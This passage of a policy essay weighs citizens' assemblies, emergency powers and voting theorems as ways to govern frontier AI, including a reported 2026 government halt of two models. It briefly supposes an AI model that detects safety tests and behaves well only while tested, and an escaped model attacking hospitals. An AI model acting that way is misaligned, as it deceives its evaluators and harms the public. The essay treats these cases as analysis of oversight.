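Assurance also fails if a company does best by racing even when it is certain that its rival will slow down, as it would if the 3 in the table were a 5. Proof of the rival's restraint would then encourage the company to pull ahead. President Trump has talked as if he sees the contest this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that the United States leads China, that he wants to keep it that way and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His administration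 rejected calls for a slowdown. Landemore and Tang could reply that he would think differently if he believed both that the danger was real and that China would stop, but inspections in China would convince him only of the second.

### A global assembly as the witness

Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which is a start on verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators use. A rival company has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

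Ordinary people could not tell from a computer log whether a company had secretly trained a larger model, so the assembly would still depend on evaluators for the facts. Its advantage would be that its members, chosen by lot rather than by a company or government, have no stake in winning the race. The assembly could also decide how much risk the public should accept by setting the thresholds itself, and leave the evaluators to assess the risk and report whether companies had crossed them.

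The idea has developed over several years. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, already proposed a global assembly alongside local ones. A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, explained how to build up to one:

1. Companies with hundreds of millions of users would have their AI models ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. The models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
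2. People would then deliberate with one another online, with AI moderators, and correct the draft.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums. A final global assembly, which the United Nations would be the natural body to convene, could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. States that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and favorable supplies of chips. The chip penalty is closer to coercion than to assurance, and it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design the best chips.

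Landemore admits that the quick first stage has weaknesses. Chatbot users do not represent humanity, the companies own the models that would summarize users' views, and those models can flatten moral differences between cultures. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. That is less reassuring for a decision about AI that might be irreversible.

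A credible lottery would be hard to hold in an authoritarian country, where citizens may not feel free to disagree with their government. Even a perfect lottery might not reassure the governments it is meant to reassure. If 100 seats were allocated by population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States 4. An American president who distrusts China might not accept a safety threshold set by that group, and a Chinese leader might suspect that its foreign organizers had chosen the witnesses and the reading material.

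### Himmelreich's case against more participation

Some critics doubt that AI needs new democratic bodies. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to the demand to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand is not based on a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, is morally shortsighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

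The objection about legitimacy is strong for ordinary products. A company that designs a photo filter does not give anyone orders, so it hardly needs a mandate from voters. The objection is weaker for a model that might cause a catastrophe, because the company would impose a grave risk on people who never chose to use the product. Someone who accepts the consent argument for such models can still agree with Himmelreich about most AI.

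His point about duplication is harder to answer. Legislatures already exist to make choices about values, and an assembly devoted to AI might overlook rival uses of the same money, such as preparing for pandemics. Defenders can say that Congress has not made the choice, but that may be a reason to press Congress rather than create a new assembly. On cost, *The urban right to AI* replies that governments should scale participation to the risk and compare its cost with that of harmful systems. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend democratization more broadly and call eight common arguments against it misconceptions.

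### No world electorate and no vote for the assembly

The consent argument implies that everyone at risk should have a say, and an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere. If only Americans voted on American models, they would be accepting a risk on behalf of Kenyans and Indonesians. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle of including everyone affected, taken seriously, would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. No world government exists to hold such votes, and many people live under governments that do not hold free elections. A treaty could stand in for a global vote, but a dictator's signature is weak evidence that the country's people consent. A rule requiring every state to agree would also let one government block the rest.

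An assembly chosen by lot avoids the need for a world election, but it gives everyone an equal chance of taking part rather than an equal say. In a global assembly of 1,000, each person's chance would be about one in eight million, and the rest of the public could not vote the members out. Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who disagree with such a panel would have to defer to it blindly, much as they would to experts. The members start out resembling the public, but after weeks of hearing evidence they know far more than the people they represent. If they deserve power because of what they have learned, the case for the assembly starts to resemble Brennan's argument for giving more power to the knowledgeable.

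Landemore's book *Open Democracy* (2020) defends choosing representatives by lot, partly because elections favor people who are ambitious and well connected. An assembly chosen by lot may resemble the public better than a parliament does, but that resemblance does not give it the authority to decide. A jury has authority because the law gives it a limited task, and a legislature could authorize an assembly in the same way. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that participatory exercises run by companies or parallel institutions cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the decision involves coercion. The referendums Landemore proposes would help in the countries that held them, because voters could reject what the assembly recommended.

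An assembly with a more limited mandate would also need less authorization. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that assemblies say how much risk society should bear and later review whether institutions acted legitimately, but not diagnose technical failures, which takes speed and specialized knowledge. There would be no time to select an assembly by lot while an escaped model was attacking hospitals. Xiyue suggests that an assembly could meet beforehand and help set the limits within which officials may act.

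## The case for emergency authority when democracy seems too slow

Officials who had to stop an escaped model within hours could not wait for an assembly, an election or a new law. The argument for letting them act alone has four premises:

1. AI capabilities change within months.
2. Laws take years.
3. By the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it, as a UN scientific panel warned in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
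4. Nobody can undo some harms, such as mass deaths or the theft of a dangerous model.

Somebody must therefore be able to act first and answer for it afterwards.

The history of the EU's AI Act supports the first two premises. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models because the proposal had none. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

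The argument is stronger for a short halt than for a ban. The threshold calculation for expert agencies justifies a year-long halt when the probability of a disaster 99 times as bad as the delay exceeds 1 percent. A 60-day halt does about a sixth as much harm, so the threshold falls to roughly 0.17 percent. But this assumes that 60 days is long enough to fix the fault or show that it is harmless, and that the halt then ends.

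Holding officials accountable afterwards for using emergency powers is also hard. If an official halts a model and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the halt prevented one.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines that after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that world, banning physics research would only have delayed the discovery, and someone would eventually have started blowing up cities.

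His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization if they could, even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

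Bostrom doubts that it would work to wait until a black ball appears before acting. Everyone understood the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system good enough to stop every would-be mass murderer would take years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key, and suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before it operates. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such surveillance would be worth its dangers.

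Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has stopped terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the people most likely to create such hazards, in militaries and giant technology firms, often control the surveillance too. For frontier AI, at least, governments do not yet need to watch everybody, because only a few companies can train the most capable models and a government can order one of them to take a model offline. Watching only those companies would no longer be enough if people could run an equally dangerous model at home.

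### Mittiga on safety and legitimacy

Bostrom's argument is about results, whereas Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues that a government's right to rule depends partly on safety. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they find acceptable. Today that usually means respecting elections and individual rights, but in other periods it meant having the right ancestors or religion.

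Normally a government can keep people safe while respecting democracy and rights. When an emergency forces a choice, Mittiga argues, safety comes first, because people who are dead or starving cannot enjoy democracy or rights. He cites Abraham Lincoln's suspension of constitutional rights during the American Civil War and the COVID-19 lockdowns as examples. He goes much further on climate change, arguing that a government could justifiably restrict meat-eating, censor climate denial and overturn referendums that rejected carbon taxes if nothing else would prevent catastrophe. He presents this as a warning to act before such measures become necessary.

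By the same reasoning, a government would damage its own right to rule if it let an AI model shut down the nation's hospitals because its procedures forbade halting the model early. But Mittiga says emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis requires, and the government must not itself be the threat. He thinks Chile's government failed to meet the last condition in 2019, when its violent response to student protests over metro fares created much of the danger it then cited to justify martial law.

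It is hard to decide when these conditions hold. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides that an emergency exists. If that person also judges whether the response is necessary and proportionate, Mittiga's conditions restrain them very little. The problem is worse with AI than with a flood, which everyone can see. AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that a president could find a qualified expert to support declaring an emergency at almost any time.

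### The withdrawal of June 2026

The United States has already tried acting first. On June 12, 2026, ten days after an executive order set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the license requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality on short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

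Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds. One was a 2018 statute that lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain what those services could do with the models. It also argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer has probably not received an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

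Accounts differ on what prompted the letter. Press reports said that a US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions two other theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the administration was escalating a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

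Few people outside the Commerce Department had a formal chance to object. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the models' risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI center. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg published it four days later.

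A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and ended the controls on June 30, which left a court little time to rule. Anthropic restored both models the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

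So the government could act quickly, and it reversed itself within 18 days, but it lacked a standard for doing so. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

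The episode is weak evidence about whether emergency action makes people safer, because outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented an attack. Lutnick's order worked because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. But officials cannot recall a model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded, so an emergency power over such models would have to apply before release.

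Kessler also told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. Officials had used this power against one urgent threat, and it had since become a way to pressure companies in ordinary times.

### Powers that outlast the danger

Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to reassert their authority. Their main recent example is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution. Congress had tried to limit the law by setting 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

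France had a similar experience after the terrorist attacks of 2015. In 2017, as its state of emergency was about to expire, parliament made several emergency powers permanent, including the power to close religious establishments, as Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes. An expiry date only forces legislators to reconsider a power. They may keep it if they are still afraid or if the police have come to rely on it.

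Cremer and Kemp's other example is the control of nuclear weapons. The American president can order a nuclear attack alone, which the scholar Elaine Scarry calls "thermonuclear monarchy". The usual defense is that the president must be able to act quickly, because a Russian missile could arrive in about half an hour. But the president can also order a first strike alone, when no missile is on its way and there might be days to consult Congress. An AI emergency law could make the same mistake if it let officials take a power designed for stopping a model that is already attacking hospitals and use it against one that might be misused next year.

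Cremer and Kemp conclude that the nuclear threat made the United States less democratic and less open without necessarily making it safer. The loss of democratic control is easier to establish than the effect on safety, which is hard to test because nobody can rerun the Cold War with shared control of the weapons.

### Do emergency powers save lives?

If emergency powers save many lives, some abuse may be worth accepting. Cremer and Kemp cite a study that they say found natural disasters kill more people when executives use more emergency provisions, but the study measured the powers that constitutions grant, whether or not anyone used them. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), a later version of that study, reports that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a disaster of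 a given severity.

The original analysis covered up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, in years when a natural disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. The two economists scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six features. Three concerned how easily a government can declare an emergency, and three concerned the powers the executive gains when it does: to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to seize property or censor the media. They compared deaths, adjusting for the number of people affected, income, population, type of government and other factors. Deaths were higher where the executive gained more power, mainly because of the power to suspend rights. Ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect overall, although big earthquakes and floods killed more people where declaring one was easy.

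The result does not prove that emergency powers cause deaths. Countries whose constitutions give the executive sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt builders, and statistical adjustments can miss such differences. The economists also found no significant difference between cases where the government had declared an emergency and cases where it had not. That is puzzling if the harm comes from using the powers, though their estimates on this point were imprecise.

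Floods are also an imperfect guide to AI, because flood rescue depends on thousands of local people who share information and act without waiting for orders, whereas halting a model takes one order to one company. The study is a good reason to keep censorship and detention out of an AI emergency law, but it is only a weak argument against a narrow power to suspend a model.

Democracies can't assume that their governments will stay within the law, either. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful states of emergency during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. Stronger rule of law was also associated with a higher risk, perhaps because governments in such countries are bound by more rules. So were more permissive emergency provisions, which suggests that giving governments broader emergency powers does not stop them from exceeding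 those powers.

### Slow legislatures and slow autocracies

Legislatures can act very fast when their members agree. In March 1933 the US Congress passed an emergency banking law on the day it received the bill. Britain's Parliament took six days to pass the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. New Zealand's Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons less than four weeks after a gunman murdered 51 people in Christchurch in 2019.

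Autocracies can be slow, particularly to admit that something has gone wrong. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told the public nothing for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until more than two weeks later. A dictator can act quickly once he knows the facts, but his subordinates have reasons to hide them from him. This matters for AI because the first sign of danger may be an engineer's report that embarrasses a powerful company or ministry.

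Mittiga observes that nearly all wealthy democracies have responded inadequately to climate change, while several authoritarian governments have adopted strict climate policies. A reply on ZNetwork argues that Western states have failed because they have too little democracy. American AI policy gives this argument some support. Most Americans would accept slower AI development in exchange for independent safety standards, but Congress has not passed any. The Senate's practice of requiring 60 votes for most bills, the president's veto and lobbying by AI companies seem more likely obstacles than voters.

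Still, the three fast laws followed a bank run, a pandemic and a massacre, when everyone could already see the harm. They undercut the premise that laws take years, but not the premise that clear evidence comes too late. A legislature can address that second problem only by authorizing action in advance. Congress had in effect done so in 2018 with the export control statute, although its members probably didn't have chatbots in mind. An emergency power is much easier to reconcile with democracy if elected representatives have debated and limited it, and can revoke it, than if an official finds it in an old law during a crisis.

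### Triggers, expiry dates and rising majorities

Two proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, would authorize emergency halts in advance. The FRONTIER text was more specific, but it would have let the Commerce Secretary keep extending a suspension without a vote in Congress.

Fixing the trigger for emergency powers in advance makes it harder to invent an emergency. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but Tech Policy Press warns that it is only an initial filter, because adjustments that need little computing power can make a model more dangerous after training without pushing it over the threshold. It recommends adding tests for dangerous capabilities and letting regulators update the criteria.

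Courts can check whether officials have respected the trigger, but a company that has to start the lawsuit may lose weeks of business before a judge hears it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case themselves. Judges have not settled how far free speech law protects AI models, but Congress could write the same requirement into a statute.

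How well an expiry date limits emergency power depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. Under current American law, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end it over a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued.

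Ackerman (2004), a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed the opposite default in an article about terrorism. The president could act alone for a week or two, after which the emergency would lapse unless a majority of Congress voted to extend it for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority: 60 percent, then 70 percent, then 80 percent for every later renewal. A real emergency should win that broad support, but a president who wanted to keep the powers for partisan reasons would soon lack the votes.

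Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were wary of any talk of setting the Constitution aside in emergencies. South Africa's experience suggests a different worry, that strict limits on one power are of little use if officials can get the same result with another. Its constitution requires a 60 percent vote in the National Assembly for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it month by month for about two years. Lutnick's use of export law was similar in that respect.

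### A 60-day halt, step by step

Suppose Congress wrote Ackerman's scheme into a law on frontier models. Government testers would give each new model 20 attempts to break into a replica of a power grid's control system, and three or more successes would trigger the power to halt it. If Congress would tolerate a model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts but not one that succeeds on 30 percent, this test would wrongly flag the first about 7.5 percent of the time and miss the second about 3.5 percent of the time. Requiring four successes would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Legislators, perhaps advised by a citizens' panel, could choose that balance before anyone knew which company it would affect.

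The halt would then need more support the longer it lasted:

| Day | What keeps the halt in force | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Commerce Secretary publishes an order with reasons | none | none |
| 7 | A judge agrees that the model met the trigger | none | none |
| 14 | Congress approves the rest of the 60 days | 218 | 51 |
| 60 | Congress renews for 60 days | 261 | 60 |
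| 120 | Congress renews for 60 days | 305 | 70 |
| 180, then every 60 days | Congress renews for 60 days | 348 | 80 |

The order would name one model, and its developer could keep running it internally to find and fix the fault. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, but the government would have to prove its case.

The obvious weakness is that on day 180, 21 senators could put a dangerous model back on the market. Those senators might represent a small part of the population, or depend on AI companies for campaign money. But by then Congress would have had six months to pass an ordinary law, which usually needs 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate and the president's signature. From day 120 onward, that would take fewer votes than a renewal, so a majority that wanted to keep the model off the market would have a reason to legislate instead of renewing the emergency powers.

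The clock would also have to keep running when a developer replaces one model with another that poses the same danger. Otherwise, since developers replace their models every few months, a Secretary could halt each new version for 60 days and never need more than a simple majority. Congress could prevent this by counting all halts of one developer's models for the same capability as a single emergency.

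In June 2026, such a law would have made the most difference in the first week. A company's warning about a weakness in the safeguards would not have been enough; government testers would also have had to confirm the danger. The public would have seen the reasons on June 12, and a judge would have ruled by June 19. The rising majorities would never have applied, because the controls ended on day 18.

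None of this would restrain an official who asks a developer to hold back a model instead of ordering it to. On June 26, according to Mayer Brown, OpenAI released its newest models to only a small group of partners because the government had requested it. Without an order, a judge had nothing to review and the restriction had no required end date. Congress could require officials to publish such requests and treat any that lasted more than 14 days as a formal halt, but a company that wanted the government's goodwill might still hold back a model and call the decision its own.

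## Whether large groups can judge technical risk better than experts

Brennan set aside the theorems about voting when he argued for screening voters. If those theorems apply to AI, an ordinary majority might judge a model's dangers better than a veto council or a panel of engineers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the best known of these theorems in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It makes three assumptions:

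- Competence: each voter has the same probability *p* of picking the correct option, and *p* is above one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.
- Sincerity: people vote for the option they believe is correct.

For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>,

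where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. Three experts with a competence of 0.8 will all be right with probability 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 0.512, and exactly two will be right with probability 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2, or 0.384. Their majority is therefore right about 90 percent of the time.

If 1,001 voters each have a competence of 0.51, their majority is right about 74 percent of the time. At 0.55, it is right more than 99 percent of the time and easily beats the three experts, but at 0.45 it is right less than 1 percent of the time. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one if competence is above one half and zero if it is below.

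Voters do not all have to be equally competent for the majority to be right. Owen, Grofman and Feld show in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that in very large groups only average competence matters. In small groups, the way competence is distributed can matter too. If three people are each right 80 percent of the time and two are always wrong, their average competence is 0.48, but their majority is right 51.2 percent of the time. *Aggregating information by voting* finds, in a model of elections in which citizens may abstain, that the ideal turnout can include voters with below-average expertise.

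The same mathematics gives an exact version of Mill's extra votes. If votes are independent and both options start out equally likely, the most reliable rule weights each vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's competence. An expert with a competence of 0.8 then gets about seven times the weight of a voter with 0.55. But the rule requires knowing everyone's competence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that any substitute, such as a university degree, might mislead.

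People can vote against their own judgment even when everyone wants the right answer. In a jury of nine, for example, a juror who thinks the defendant is guilty may realize that her vote will matter only if the other eight split evenly. In that case, four competent colleagues must believe the defendant is innocent. That makes innocence more likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit a defendant they all think is guilty. This is less of a worry in a national election, where a single vote so rarely matters that people have little reason to vote strategically.

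### When everyone relies on the same evidence

Independence is much harder to defend. People who vote in secret may still have read the same report on a safety test, and if that report is wrong, they will tend to make the same mistake.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes voters who share one body of evidence and have no other access to the facts that produced it. A voter's competence is then the probability of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would, and even an ideal observer will be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

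Suppose that everyone relies on one source, which misleads in a fifth of cases. Let *M* be the probability, from Condorcet's formula, that a majority reads the source properly. The majority is right if it reads good evidence properly or happens to misread misleading evidence, so

*P* = 0.8*M* + 0.2(1 − *M*).

Since *M* can't exceed 1, no number of voters can get beyond 80 percent.

| Group | Competence | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, one shared source |
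|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 voters | 0.51 | 74% | 64% |
| 1,001 voters | 0.55 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 3 experts | 0.80 | 90% | 74% |
| 3 experts | 0.95 | 99% | 80% |

Adding independent sources would improve a group's accuracy more than adding voters. If a million people all relied on one source that was right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote would also be right 80 percent of the time. A majority vote among just three people would be right about 90 percent of the time if each had their own source of that quality and read it perfectly.

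### Repaired versions of the theorem

Krishna Ladha, in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), let votes be correlated and asked how much correlation a majority can tolerate. He showed that a majority is sure to beat its average member if the average correlation between votes is low enough. For a very large group, the limit is

((*p* − 0.5) / *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

When competence is 0.55, the limit on correlation is only about 0.008. At that level, learning that one voter is right raises the probability that another is right from 55 percent to about 55.4 percent. The votes of people who watch the same news programs are probably more correlated than that. When competence is 0.8, the limit rises to 0.14. Above the limit, a majority may still do better than its members, but Ladha's result no longer guarantees it.

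In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann point out that Condorcet's assumptions are in tension. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences several voters at once, such as a news report or a popular theory. But some of these influences are misleading, and then the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that competence, the probability that a voter is right, tends to be above one half. For example, it must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4, and 0.7 at least as often as it is 0.3.

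Under these assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable, but they don't approach certainty. Suppose the evidence is helpful on 70 percent of questions, where each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, and misleading on the rest, where the chance is 40 percent. A single voter is right 54 percent of the time. Under Condorcet's theorem, a large enough group of such voters would be almost certain to be right, but under Dietrich and Spiekermann's, the group's accuracy approaches only 70 percent. This is a large improvement on 54 percent, but an expert who was right 75 percent of the time would still be more reliable than a group of any size.

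### Experts who trained alike

The same limit applies to experts. Dietrich and List intended their model for expert panels as well as juries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared methods and hypotheses among the influences that make people err together. If an AI model detects a safety test and behaves well only during the test, the result will mislead every engineer who relies on it, no matter how many there are.

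A unanimous panel can therefore be less convincing than it looks. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and the standard test gives the wrong result for a fifth of dangerous models and a fifth of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 safe ones. If all the experts rely only on this test, a model they unanimously call dangerous has a 40 in 230 chance of being dangerous, or about 17 percent, however large the panel is. A model they unanimously call safe has a 10 in 770 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.3 percent.

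Seventeen percent is high enough for an agency to halt a model whether legislators have set the threshold at 1 percent or 10 percent. With a 1 percent threshold, the agency should halt even a model that every expert on the panel calls safe. A second test with a different design would help the agency much more than additional experts would.

### Hong and Page's theorem about diversity

Lu Hong and Scott Page, two American social scientists, studied groups that solve problems together rather than only vote, as Condorcet's voters do. In 2004 they published a theorem that people often summarize as "diversity trumps ability". An example adapted from Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) illustrates the idea.

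Suppose engineers are looking for the best of four safeguards, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ana can turn the 25-point design into the 50-point one and the 75-point design into the 100-point one. Ben can only turn the 50-point design into the 75-point one. If each starts from a random design, Ana ends up with 75 points on average and Ben with about 69, so Ana is the better engineer. Two engineers with Ana's skills would still get stuck at 50 whenever she does, but Ana and Ben together always reach 100.

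The theorem says that for some group size, a random group of problem-solvers will almost surely outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a big pool. It needs these conditions:

- The problem is hard enough that nobody always finds the best solution alone.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- Whenever the current solution is not the best one, somebody can improve it.
- Everyone ranks the solutions in the same order, without ties.
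- People take turns improving the solution, and an exact copy of a person adds nothing to that person's work.
- There is a single best problem-solver, and the supply of copies of everyone is unlimited.

### Landemore's argument from diversity

Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) uses this theorem to argue that democracy makes better decisions than its rivals, including a council of experts. She models democracy as deliberation among equals followed by majority rule. Including everyone maximizes what she calls cognitive diversity, the variety of ways in which people understand a problem and predict what will happen. She argues that this diversity matters more than the members' individual ability.

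She adds that nobody can know in advance which problems a country will face, and therefore which kinds of ability it will need. A legislature that chose a council of machine-learning experts in 2020 might have found by 2026 that it needed people who understood power grids and export law. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem, but it gives less support to including everyone when the question is already known and narrow, such as whether a particular safeguard blocks a particular attack.

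Even if the theorem applied perfectly to politics, it might not support giving everyone an equal vote. In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) reports the objection that a group could leave out people who would add neither competence nor diversity and still have both.

### The mathematicians' objections

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated because it omits the condition that no two solutions are equally good. She called the corrected theorem trivial.

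She explained why with a die. Each face stands for one of six problem-solvers, and face 1 is the best. Rolling the die 50 times picks a random group of 50, which will almost certainly include all six people. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results will almost certainly give 50 copies of number 1. By assumption, the six together always solve the problem, number 1 alone sometimes fails, and copies add nothing, so the random group must do better. Real employers and governments choose among distinct people, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

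Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation in which simple search programs looked for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Ten programs chosen at random from the 6,840 tested did better working together than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but groups of ten that she made as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment illustrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, not diversity.

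The economist Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page in his reply to Thompson, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017). A defender can say that Hong and Page's missing condition is easy to add and that a simple theorem may still draw attention to something people overlook. Managers who hire by test score alone might well end up with a team whose members all get stuck in the same place. That is a reason to check a team for blind spots, but the theorem can't show how often real teams of experts have them.

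Romaniega took the objection further in 2023. Without copies, the best problem-solvers in the pool may include everyone the random group needs, and the theorem can fail. He also proved a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions he considers more realistic because they allow disagreement and need no copies. He uses it to show that the choice of assumptions largely determines whether ability or diversity comes out ahead, and doesn't claim that it describes society. He still considers diversity one important factor among others.

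Romaniega also found an error in Landemore's use of another of Page's results. When people average their estimates, the squared error of the average equals their mean squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Landemore inferred that an extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as an extra unit of ability. But changing the estimates to increase their variance usually changes their mean squared error too. Suppose the true risk is 4 percent. Estimates of 2 and 6 percent average to exactly 4. If the second person says 16 instead of 6, the variance rises from 4 to 49, but the mean squared error rises from 4 to 74, so the squared error of the average rises from 0 to 25.

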